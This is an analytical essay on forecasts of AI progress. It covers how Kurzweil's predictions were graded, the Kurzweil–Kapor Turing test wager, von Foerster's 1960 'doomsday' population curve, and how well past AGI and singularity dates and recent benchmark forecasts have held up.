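Progress could speed itself up for a while and then stop doing so. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt", and they expect it if AI improves some parts of the process much more than others. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total cost to 55%, so training becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Making it a hundred times as efficient raises the figure to 1.98, and no improvement to that process alone can raise it to 2. Some processes also have their own limits. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

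Anthropic has already run into a limit of this kind. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude now writes code faster than people can review it. If AI takes over the reviewing, something else will limit the pace, possibly the supply of chips for experiments.

AI may also run out of easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but reaches only the low branches, so people still have to climb for the rest. METR tested this with the NanoGPT speedrun. Six AI models started from an already highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 each to spend. The Decoder reports that AI agents' contributions have been small so far. This fits the comparison, since people had already found most of the easy gains, but more capable models may find harder ones.

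Choosing what to try next is one of the harder parts of research, and AI is getting better at it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic test in which Claude models from 2025 made better research decisions than people half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Better decisions can prevent weeks of failed experiments, but making them is different from coming up with an idea as useful as the transformer.

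*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that extreme explosion scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. An early acceleration could also be hard to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues think the most likely acceleration in the near term is a narrow one, in which AI gets rapidly better at programming, mathematics and making algorithms more efficient, but not at work whose results are hard to check. Scores on many benchmarks would then rise sharply while AGI remained much further off. AGI would come closer quickly if a narrow system found a way for AI to learn from very few examples or to keep learning while in use.

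## How Kurzweil's dated predictions have turned out

Kurzweil says that 86% of his predictions for 2009 came true. When volunteers graded the same predictions, only 30% to 42% of their ratings were "true" or "weakly true", and the share fell to about a quarter for his 2019 predictions. He was often right about where technology was going but expected it to get there too soon, and the delays vary so much that no simple correction makes his dates reliable. His most important prediction, that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, is still open and looks more likely to come true than one would expect from his record.

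### Where the 86% comes from

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described what life would be like in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He later graded the book's 147 predictions for 2009 himself, in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). He rated 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. By "essentially correct" he mostly meant that a prediction was likely to come true within a year or two. He added the first two grades together to get 127 of 147, or 86%.

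A few months earlier he had given himself an even better score. In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov suggested that seven of the predictions looked wrong. According to *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, a critique by the science journalist John Rennie in IEEE Spectrum, Kurzweil replied that the book made 108 predictions, of which 89 were entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, together 94% of the total. By October he was counting 39 more predictions in the book, and the number he considered only partially correct had risen from 3 to 17.

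Futurists who grade their own predictions usually seem to give themselves high marks. In the blog post *more on technological forecasting accuracy*, another forecaster calls Kurzweil's grades "essentially sound" and reports a similar review of his own forecasts from the 1990s. He judged 66% correct and 22% essentially correct, for a total of 88%.

### What other graders found

Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, tried to get a more independent answer. He first graded ten randomly chosen 2009 predictions himself. Five were true to some extent, four were false to some extent, and he couldn't classify the last. If 86% of the predictions had been right by his standards, a random ten would include five or fewer correct ones less than 1% of the time. The gap between Armstrong and Kurzweil therefore comes from how they graded rather than from chance.

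He then split the chapter on 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale: true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Nine people answered his call directly, and a second group, who took part through the volunteer website Youtopia, rated the statements much more harshly. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019. Thirty-four people gave 3,078 ratings in total, and 24 of them rated every statement.

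| Grader | Predictions | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 65% |

The volunteers' percentages are shares of ratings, not of predictions. In the 2019 exercise, 12% of the ratings were a plain "true", but this doesn't mean that 12% of the predictions came true, because the assessors often disagreed about which statements deserved that grade. If we average the ratings for each statement and round to the nearest grade, only 3 of the 105 statements come out as "true" and 32 as "false". Averaging makes both grades harder to reach, because a few dissenters can pull a statement towards the middle.

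Kurzweil's accuracy is lower still if every part of a prediction must be true as written. The mid-2010s version of Wikipedia's list of his predictions has 59 items due by 2019 that are specific enough to grade this way, and 4 of them (7%) pass. This standard is hard on long items, some of which contain five or six separate claims. But most of the predictions that passed were safe ones, such as that the world would avoid a global economic collapse and that deaf people would use cochlear implants, which were already spreading in 1999.

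### How the same prediction gets different grades

Some predictions were clearly right. Kurzweil said people would primarily use portable computers in 2009, and in the third quarter of 2008 laptops outsold desktops worldwide for the first time, by 38.6 million to 38.5 million. He also said people would get music, films and books as data files, without a physical object. Smartphones, downloads and e-book readers had made this familiar by 2009, though discs and printed books were still common.

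Splitting a prediction into separate statements can change Kurzweil's score. He wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. As one of the volunteers pointed out, the first statement is false and the second is true, so he scores 50% if they count separately. If they count as one prediction, he scores nothing, or perhaps half a point for a statement that needed no foresight. Splitting can also lower his score, because when three statements depend on a fourth that is wrong, one mistake counts as four misses.

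Whether the dictation prediction counts as correct depends on how leniently it is graded. Kurzweil predicted that people would create most text by speaking, using software far more accurate than human transcriptionists. He graded this "partially correct" because a dictation app had become popular on the iPhone in December 2009, although he conceded that most text was not dictated. The only clearly correct part was his prediction that keyboards would still be in use.

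Kurzweil predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry, and graded this correct because people carried phones in their pockets and wore iPods on their sleeves. He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He called this essentially correct by counting the printer on the desk and treating a chip with several processing cores as several computers. Most readers in 1999 would surely have understood both predictions differently.

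A grade can also depend on small differences in wording. Kurzweil said that computer displays built into eyeglasses "are also used" in 2009, and he marked this correct because a few products existed and he had never said they would be common. By that standard the prediction could hardly fail, because military pilots already had helmet-mounted displays when he made it. But he also defended his prediction that three-dimensional chips would be "commonly used", even though his own review cites a forecast that the main new kind of 3-D chip would reach only 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015.

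Kurzweil expected the top supercomputer of 2009 to perform 20 quadrillion operations a second (20 petaflops). io9's *Can Ray Kurzweil’s Rosy Predictions Stand Up To Fact-Checking?* reports that *Newsweek* pointed out in 2009 that the fastest machine had only just passed one petaflop. Kurzweil answered that he regarded all of Google as one giant supercomputer, which could do 20. He had a better defence a year later, when IBM was building a 20-petaflop machine that was due to start work in 2012. His prediction was therefore too high by a factor of almost 20, but only three years early. Because computing performance grows exponentially, these are two measures of the same error, and the number of years gives a fairer idea of its size.

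### Were the predictions bold?

IEEE Spectrum complains that many of Kurzweil's predictions have so many loopholes that they can hardly fail. In February 2005, for example, he told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010, becoming small enough to vanish into clothing and surroundings, while images went straight to the retina. This was wrong if taken literally, but if he only meant that people would use smartphones and other small devices, it was already true in 2005, and some of the audience probably had one with them. The article's other main complaint is that he changes standards, objecting to "myopic" readings of his words when they count against him and relying on the exact wording when it helps.

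The other complaint is that his clearest successes weren't original. Admirers often praise him for foreseeing in 1990 that people would use portable computers to reach international networks of libraries and databases. But by 1987 the French were already using almost three million Minitel network terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers. This is a good reason not to call him a prophet, but a weaker reason to doubt his accuracy. Only about 2 million people had internet access in 1990, and many experts doubted that online services would ever appeal to ordinary Americans. Successful ideas also tend to look more obvious in hindsight.

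Kurzweil's defenders say his predictions were bold, so even a modest success rate is impressive. Armstrong partly agrees. He thinks 30% is much better than chance, because a detailed prediction can go wrong in many more ways than it can go right. He considers Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who is very bad at judging himself. Kurzweil predicted in 1999, when it was far from obvious, that in 2019 people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did. Volunteers rated this among the most accurate of his statements about 2019.

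Nobody knows what score to expect by chance. Suppose a forecaster makes 80 safe predictions, each 95% likely to come true, and 20 wild ones, each 5% likely. On average, 76 of the safe ones and 1 of the wild ones will come true, so he scores 77% without knowing anything special. We can't judge from his hits whether to trust the wild predictions, which are the ones people remember. Predictions can also depend on each other. If ten predictions all assume faster chips, the forecaster will probably get nearly all of them right or nearly all wrong, so they amount to only one or two predictions.

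Scoring the predictions better would require estimates of their likelihood made before the outcomes were known. If other informed people had made such estimates in 1999, Kurzweil could now get more credit for hits that they had thought improbable. A commenter under *Assessing Kurzweil* had noted in the margins of the book, as a high-school student, which predictions he agreed with. His notes offer roughly the right kind of comparison, but they record only one teenager's views.

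Vague wording needs a separate check, in which half of the graders could rate a prediction and the other half its opposite, without knowing who made the prediction. If 60% of the first group agree that cables are disappearing and 60% of the second agree that they are not, the total is 120%, and the statement is too vague to test.

### Ten years early, or twice too fast?

The best-known defence is that many of the predictions came true late. Some readers have suggested that Kurzweil is ten years early, so that the world of 2019 looked like the one he predicted for 2009. Others think he expects everything to happen twice as fast as it does. Both readings move his predictions for 2009 to 2019, because he made them ten years ahead, but they give different dates for his later predictions.

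| Prediction | Made in | Kurzweil's date | If he is ten years early | If he is twice too fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life in 2009 | 1999 | 2009 | 2019 | 2019 |
| Life in 2019 | 1999 | 2019 | 2029 | 2039 |
| A computer passes the Turing test | 1999 | 2029 | 2039 | 2059 |
| The Singularity | 2005 | 2045 | 2055 | 2085 |

The simplest test is to look at how late individual predictions were.

| Prediction | Due | Came true |
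|---|---|---|
| A computer beats the world chess champion | 1998 | 1997 |
| A 20-petaflop supercomputer | 2009 | 2012 |
| A US company worth more than $1 trillion | 2009 | 2018 |
| People commonly use phones to translate conversations | 2009 | Around the late 2010s |
| People create most text by dictation | 2009 | Not yet |
| Life expectancy rises by more than a year every year | 2011 | Not yet |
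| Carbon nanotubes are a prevalent material for computer circuits | 2019 | Not yet |

Neither rule fits, because both would have put the supercomputer in 2019, seven years too late, and neither explains why a fair number of the predictions for 2009 came true on time. The trillion-dollar company and the translating phone fit both rules, so they don't favor either one. Hardware seems to have been late by a smaller factor, about 1.3. The supercomputer took 13 years from 1999 instead of 10, and since 2005 the price-performance of computing has taken about 1.3 times as long to double as Kurzweil's formula implied.

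Predictions that come true late are also weaker evidence than they seem. Most of his predictions stay true once they come true, so his score will tend to rise for as long as technology advances. Predictions also sometimes come true for reasons that have little to do with his theory. He expected most teaching and meetings to be remote by 2019, and in many places they were in 2020, because of the pandemic. Kurzweil says he began studying technological trends because most inventions fail through bad timing. IEEE Spectrum observes that a company that had planned its products around his dates for self-driving cars or speech translation could have been in trouble.

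One commenter under *Assessing Kurzweil* found that Kurzweil did much better on software than on hardware and biology, where he overestimated how much would change. Speech recognition, live captions and machine translation all arrived, though several were about ten years late. He also predicted that massively parallel neural networks and genetic algorithms would be widely used by 2019. He was right about neural networks, which few people would have expected in 1999, but genetic algorithms never became nearly as important.

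Kurzweil's predictions about virtual reality did worst. The assessors of his 2019 predictions agreed unanimously on only five statements, all about virtual reality, and rated all five false. These included predictions that phone calls would routinely show three-dimensional images of the other person, and that people would often prefer virtual touch to the real thing even with a partner nearby. His nanotechnology forecasts also did badly. Software probably has an advantage because people can download it to devices they already own, while convincing artificial touch needs new hardware that people also have to want.

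Kurzweil's prediction about life expectancy started from a small exaggeration. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. The actual gain was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, much of it from fewer early deaths in poorer countries. By 2016, 15 years after the prediction, he had postponed the date by 18 years, to 2029.

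Of Kurzweil's two most famous predictions, the one for 2029 is mainly about software, where his record is best. The other, a merger of minds and machines by 2045, depends on nanotechnology and medicine, where his record is poor.

### The bet on 2029

In 2002, Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor put up $20,000 for a bet on the 2029 date. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes the Turing test before the end of that year. The money will go, with interest, to a charity the winner chooses. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules, which are much stricter than most popular versions of the test.

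1. Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three humans, by text message. Each interview lasts two hours, so a full trial takes 24 hours of conversation.
2. The candidates may invent a life story. The humans must not have enhanced their intelligence with machines or genetic engineering.
3. Each judge says which candidates are human and ranks all four from least to most human.
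4. The computer passes if it convinces at least two judges that it is human and its median rank equals or beats that of at least two of the humans.

A committee of three will settle the details. Kurzweil and Kapor will each serve on it or name someone to serve instead, and together they will choose the third member. The foundation that runs the bet does not have to hold more than two test sessions before the final one in 2029.

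In *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), Kapor argued that a computer would have to communicate by text at least as competently as a person. The ranking rule requires something close to that, but the result also depends heavily on luck. If the judges couldn't tell a machine from a person at all, ranked the four candidates at random, and called only the lowest one a machine, the machine would still pass only 56% of the time, because one of the humans could easily seem more human by chance.

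The rules require at least three trials per session but don't specify how many the computer must pass. With exactly three trials, the perfect imitator would have a 92% chance of passing at least one, a 59% chance of passing at least two and an 18% chance of passing all three. So if the machines are good enough by 2029, the committee's decision on this point could determine who wins.

Kurzweil has held his Turing test prediction to a strict standard. When people claimed in 2014 that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test, he rejected the claim and published a transcript of his own conversation with it. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expects a long period of dubious claims before a machine really passes. Language models now converse far better than Goostman did and can fool many people in a short chat. A two-hour interview is harder to pass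 because the judge has time to return to earlier answers, set unfamiliar problems and look for knowledge that no single person would have.

Forecasters nevertheless think Kurzweil will probably win. By September 2025, 524 people had answered Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), which asks about this bet, and they gave him an 85% chance. Yet on a separate Metaculus question about a long, adversarial Turing test, the median forecast is 2029, which implies only slightly better than even odds of a pass by the end of that year. The two groups of forecasters may have disagreed, or they may have expected the bet's committee to be more lenient. The 85% seems a little high, because even an excellent machine could fail the test, and somebody has to build one for the purpose. AI companies have little commercial reason to make a model that hides its abilities and pretends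 to be human.

If a computer first passes the test in 2033, Kapor will win the bet. Kurzweil argues that his vision would still be "essentially correct", since his critics say he is wrong by decades or centuries, not by four years. An error of four years in a forecast made 30 years ahead would indeed be small, and better than most of his record. But a critic who expected a computer to pass in 2040 would also have been fairly close, so Kurzweil's argument works only against people who thought it would take far longer or never happen.

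Kurzweil treats passing the Turing test as proof of human-level intelligence, but many current definitions of AGI require more. He could conceivably win the bet before AGI exists, if a machine convinced the three judges that it was human but could not do office work to an employee's standard. The best models of 2026 fell short of that standard in Epoch AI's tests. He could also lose the bet after AGI arrives, because a system that did most jobs better than people might reveal itself to the judges by being too capable.

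## How other singularity and human-level AI dates have turned out

Every predicted date for human-level AI or a singularity that has passed was wrong, unless one accepts Musk's and Altman's claim that the singularity has already begun. This record is weaker evidence against such forecasts than it seems, because as long as neither event has happened, any past date must be wrong, however good the reasoning behind it. We can learn more from why particular forecasts failed, and from forecasts of smaller steps, which experts have recently tended to expect later than they happened.

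### Dates that have come due

Some early dates came from founders of the field, including the economist Herbert Simon. In 1958 he and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, Simon expected machines to be able to do any human work within twenty years. The roboticist Hans Moravec based the dates in *Mind Children* (1988) on computing power. In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky hoped that his small institute would build an AI that surpassed people. The table also includes forecasts by the mathematician Alan Turing and the writer J. Storrs Hall, as summarised in *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012).

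| Forecaster | Event | Date given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Machines pass the Turing test 30% of the time | 2000 | Missed, though language models can now do this in short chats |
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | A computer is world chess champion | 1968 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon, 1965 | Machines can do any work a person can | 1985 | Missed |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | 2000 | Missed |
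| Moravec, 1988 | A supercomputer matches the brain's computing power | 2010 | Met early, by his estimate of the brain |
| Vinge, 1993 | People have the means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | No such intelligence yet; his outer limit is 2030 |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | AI surpasses humans | About 2008 or 2010, and by 2020 | Missed |
| Hall, 2011 | AI replaces scientists and other thinking professions | 2021 | Missed |
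| Musk, 2020 | AI is vastly smarter than humans | 2025 | Missed |
| Musk, 2024 | AI is smarter than the smartest human | End of 2026 | A few weeks left |

Moravec's forecast is the most instructive. He thought that about 10¹³ calculations per second would match a brain. The fastest supercomputer of 2009 could do a hundred times as many, but nobody knew how to make it think. Moravec didn't expect robots with human intelligence to be common until about 2038, so he may still be right. But the delay since 2010 is a strong reason to doubt any forecast that assumes intelligence will follow soon after the hardware.

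Vinge's forecast is harder to grade than Simon's because he predicted when the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist. If someone builds it in 2029 with methods that existed in 2023, Vinge will arguably have been right about the means.

A forecaster's standing was a poor guide to accuracy. In their proposal, the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference hoped that a small group could make a significant advance towards thinking machines in one summer. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) conclude in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that this would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time, since it came from the leading people in the field, but it was wildly wrong. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider whom many AI researchers disliked, did much better with his criticism of early AI.

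### The curve that reached infinity on 13 November 2026

The clearest case to check is a forecast about human population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated in *Doomsday* (1960) that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

They started from the standard equation for a population of N members that grows at a rate a:

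dN/dt = aN.

Biologists usually assume that a falls as a population becomes more crowded, because its members compete for food. This gives a logistic curve, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles quite well. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that humans are different because they communicate and work together. More people could then mean better technology and faster growth, so they let a rise with N:

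a = a₀N^(1/k), which gives N = K/(t₀ − t)^k.

Here t₀ is the date when N becomes infinite. They fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and got

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

Because the exponent is almost 1, the population roughly doubles each time the number of years remaining halves. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%.

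The point 0.87 of the way through a year falls in mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The population biologist Joel Cohen said the exact day was a joke (Gibbs 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*). The forecast's margin of error was five and a half years either way.

The next table compares the formula with rounded population estimates, which are for mid-year unless the table gives a month. The figure of 8 billion for November 2022 comes from DataReportal's *Digital 2026*, and the projection for July 2026 comes from Statistics Times' *World population* (2026).

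| Date | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| November 2022 | 45 | 8.0 |
| July 2026 | 480 | 8.3 |

The formula predicted population well for over thirty years. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) quotes the economist Javier Birchenall, who finds that it was consistently more accurate than the projections of demographers, who kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter around 1993. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the mathematician Willms puts population still slightly ahead of the formula's curve in 1994, halfway to the predicted date.

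### Why a good fit failed

The theory's central assumption, that growth speeds up as the population rises, failed within a few years of publication, long before the totals showed it. According to the formula, population should grow by 0.99/(2026.87 − t) a year, which is 1.5% in 1960, 2.1% in 1980 and 3.8% in 2000. DeGeurin (2026) points out in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* that the actual rate peaked in the early 1960s, just after the paper appeared. The peak was a little over 2%, and by the start of the 2000s the rate had fallen to 1.2%. The total still stayed above the formula's figure for about thirty years, because in 1960 the population was already larger than the formula gave and was growing faster than it required.

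The assumption failed because people chose to have fewer children, which Cohen says von Foerster didn't allow for. The average woman had 3.3 children in 1990 and has about 2.3 now, according to UN figures reported by IISD, a policy institute. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) puts today's birth rate at slightly less than half its 1960 level.

Von Foerster and colleagues had named almost exactly this remedy. They calculated that the birth rate would have to fall by about half, to a little over two children per family, and thought this would be extraordinarily difficult to arrange. Rocha (2026) argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that they never believed in the doomsday and wanted to show that a society can regulate itself. That seems fair, since their paper's subtitle includes the condition "if it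 grows as it has grown". Still, when mathematicians and demographers attacked the paper in letters to *Science*, the three defended both the formula and its conclusions.

Their margin of error was also much too small, because it covers only the scatter of the data around the chosen curve and not the possibility that the curve itself is wrong. *End of the world in 2026?*, a blog post with an interactive version of the formula, shows that an exponent of 1.17 and a doomsday around 2100, more than seventy years after 2026, also fit the same data reasonably well.

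The paper understated how far it was extrapolating. It said that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. By 1960, it said, the date was known to within about ten years, because the curve had to be extended only 4% beyond the last observation. That 4% is a share of the years since Christ, and over the same extension the projected population rises from under 3 billion to infinity. Run backwards, the formula puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed, which should have been a warning that it held only for a limited period.

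Birchenall thinks von Foerster wrongly assumed that the conditions of his own time were permanent. An observer in 200 BCE who extended the trends of the Stone Age farmers would have expected today's population by the year 1000. The physicist Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, reaches a similar view with data from 10,000 BCE onwards. Population growth was exponential and very slow until around 1700, when it became hyperbolic. A single curve covering two thousand years doesn't show that change, or that another might follow.

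Models of an intelligence explosion use nearly the same equation as von Foerster's population model. If k is 1, his model becomes dN/dt = a₀N². AI ability grows the same way in the simplest explosion model, where AI systems do all the research and improvements don't get harder to find. Both models depend on a loop. For population, more people produced better technology, and better technology supported more people, until richer parents chose smaller families and the second link broke. For AI, better systems have to lead to more research, which takes chips and money. AI systems have no reason to limit how many copies are made, and a company will make more as long as that is profitable. But a decision by investors or governments could break the loop, as parents' decisions did, and it might not be predictable from the earlier data.

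### Ninety-five predictions of human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala used a larger sample of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range. The dates were often fifty years apart, but 34 of the 95 (36%) were 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. One popular explanation is that a date twenty years away is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important but too distant for anyone to check during their career.

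The best-known conclusion of Armstrong and Sotala (2012), that experts' predictions looked like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column showing who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of a model or argument. As a result, Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared among both the experts and the non-experts. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post of the same title, and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because the data were public. By then, Armstrong and colleagues had repeated the conclusion in their 2014 paper.

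Armstrong then divided the predictions by the forecasters' actual fields.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers are the most optimistic of the groups, perhaps because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. Armstrong still sees a preference for dates 10 to 25 years away in every group except "others", though he calls the data "incredibly sparse".

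For its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results, repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years and entries that weren't really about general AI from the collection, then added a few missing forecasts, which left 65. The median year was still 2030 by Armstrong's method. AI Impacts also estimated the first year in which each statement implies that AI is more likely than not, and the median was 2037. Among forecasts made since 2000, the median was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers.

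AI Impacts also compared these public statements with surveys of similar people and found that the survey dates were roughly a decade later. People who expect AI soon have more reason to announce it than people who expect little progress for fifty years. The dates people volunteer in interviews and essays are therefore likely to be earlier than their profession as a whole expects, even if everyone who volunteers one is sincere.

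Forecasts made after 2000 put AI about as far ahead as those made before 2000, so the predicted date has moved later over time. The six forecasts from before 1980 were more optimistic. All gave a wait shorter than the median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only once in 64 times. Forecasters can keep moving the date later without being biased if AGI depends on breakthroughs that arrive at random. A forecaster who says "twenty years" in 1985 and hears of no breakthrough should say "twenty years" again in 2005. This reasoning doesn't apply to forecasts based on a steady trend. If the trend is on schedule, the predicted date should get one year closer every year.

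### Do people expect the singularity just before they die?

Some critics suspect that forecasters choose dates they can live to see. The writer Kevin Kelly stated this as a "law" in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (Kelly, 2007), naming it after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. In a 1993 talk, Maes compared the year each person expected to upload their mind to a computer with the year that person would turn 70. She reportedly found that the two matched in every case, but she didn't keep the data.

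Kelly collected his own set of singularity predictions, and half of them fell within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming a lifespan of 100 years. This is weak support for a law about "most" predictions, and 100 is a generous lifespan. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045, so his date supports the law if we assume he lives to 100 and counts against it if we assume 80.

A stricter version, in which people expect AI at the very end of their lives, is clearly false for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala tested it on the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan, and only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If everyone expected AI at the end of an 80-year life, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of 50 years and a 60-year-old a wait of 20, so the correlation between age and predicted wait would be close to −1. AI Impacts found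 almost no correlation (−0.017).

Kelly's looser version is harder to test, because a 40-year-old who says "twenty years" for any reason has picked a date within their own lifetime. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* adds that the supposed motive is a wish to escape death. Uploading or a singularity might make that possible, but human-level AI alone would not, so wishful thinking could affect singularity dates even if it doesn't affect dates for human-level AI. The only evidence for this is Maes's lost data and Kelly's small sample.

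### Forecasts that were too slow

Recent forecasts of AI performance on particular tests, by contrast, have often been too low. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI scores on a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected the best AI system to solve about 13% of them by mid-2022, but it solved 50%.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test in 2022, with subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions. The median superforecaster gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the median expert gave it 8.6%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. This fits the pattern of Steinhardt's contest and of the AI Impacts surveys, where the median date moved much closer after ChatGPT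 came out, although one surprise doesn't prove that a forecaster is badly calibrated.

Sceptics have also been wrong. On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a long list of dated predictions, which he has graded every New Year since. He predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024. Most passengers would surely count it as driverless, though a strict grader might not, because remote staff still help the cars when they run into difficulty.

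Brooks deserves credit for publishing dated predictions that could prove wrong and for reviewing them later. However, many of them have the form "not before year X", which can fail only if the event happens before that year. He therefore scores well in every year that nothing happens, while those years count against people who predict early dates.

A forecaster can underestimate AI's test scores and still be right to doubt that AGI is near. In Epoch AI's workplace tests, models with excellent benchmark scores fell short of what a good employee would do. A forecaster in 2022 could have been far too pessimistic about olympiad mathematics but roughly right about how much office work AI would take over by 2026. Progress on tests is easier to check than progress in the workplace, so we know more about errors in forecasting test scores.

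*AI 2027*, the scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that progress on its measurable predictions had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of its descriptive predictions were on track. At that pace, something the scenario expected after two years would take about three. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, as Kurzweil did when he gave himself 86%, but their grade is more believable because they reported a shortfall.

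The first year is also the easiest part of that scenario to get right, because it mostly required existing trends to continue. In the later part, AI systems take over AI research and speed it up dramatically. Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace in 2025 gives little information about whether that will happen. If it does, progress could catch up with the scenario's dates, but otherwise the predicted events would take far more than half as long again.

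### What a run of failed dates can show

Armstrong and Sotala's collection contained 15 predictions whose dates had passed by 2012, and all 15 had failed. That count is a poor measure of how far off the predictions were, because every prediction of human-level AI by 2012 had to fail if human-level AI didn't exist by then. The count would have been 15 out of 15 even if human-level AI had arrived in 2013.

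The failures also all concern one event, so they aren't independent. If a hundred people each said in 1965 that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 1985, its failure to arrive by then would be one miss shared by all of them. If people made the same forecast again in 1985 and 2005, each time giving AGI a 50% chance of arriving over the next 20 years, it would fail to arrive by 2025 one time in eight (½ × ½ × ½) even if their odds were right every time.

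What should change a forecast is the time that has passed. Take somebody who in 2005 gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2045, spread evenly over the forty years. By November 2026, almost 22 of those years have gone by, and they accounted for about 27 percentage points. Of the remaining 73 points, 23 lie before 2045, so the chance is now

23 ÷ 73 ≈ 31%.

This is a considerable drop, but the forecaster would have to make it regardless of how many people, if any, had predicted AGI for 2010. It also accounts only for the fact that AGI hasn't arrived since 2005. There has been a great deal of other news, much of it about AI systems doing things that forecasters thought unlikely, and this can easily raise the chance by more than the years without AGI lowered it.

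Chess shows that a long run of failures can be misleading. Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would beat the world champion by 1968, but computers kept failing to do so for almost three decades after that date. Kurzweil predicted that a computer would succeed by 1998, and one did in 1997. He had better evidence than Simon and Newell, because chess programs had been improving steadily for years and their ratings were getting close to the champion's.

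Old failures count most against new forecasts that use the same reasoning. Moravec's hardware forecast came true but human-level AI did not follow, which weakens any argument that infers intelligence directly from computing power, including part of Kurzweil's. Von Foerster's curve counts against forecasts that get a date by fitting a formula to past growth. Simon's errors are a reason for caution about trusting a forecast just because a leading researcher made it. But none of these forecasters could point to machines that were already doing a measurable part of AI research. Forecasts that rely on this evidence have almost no record yet. *AI 2027* is one of the first, and the dates that would really test it are still ahead.
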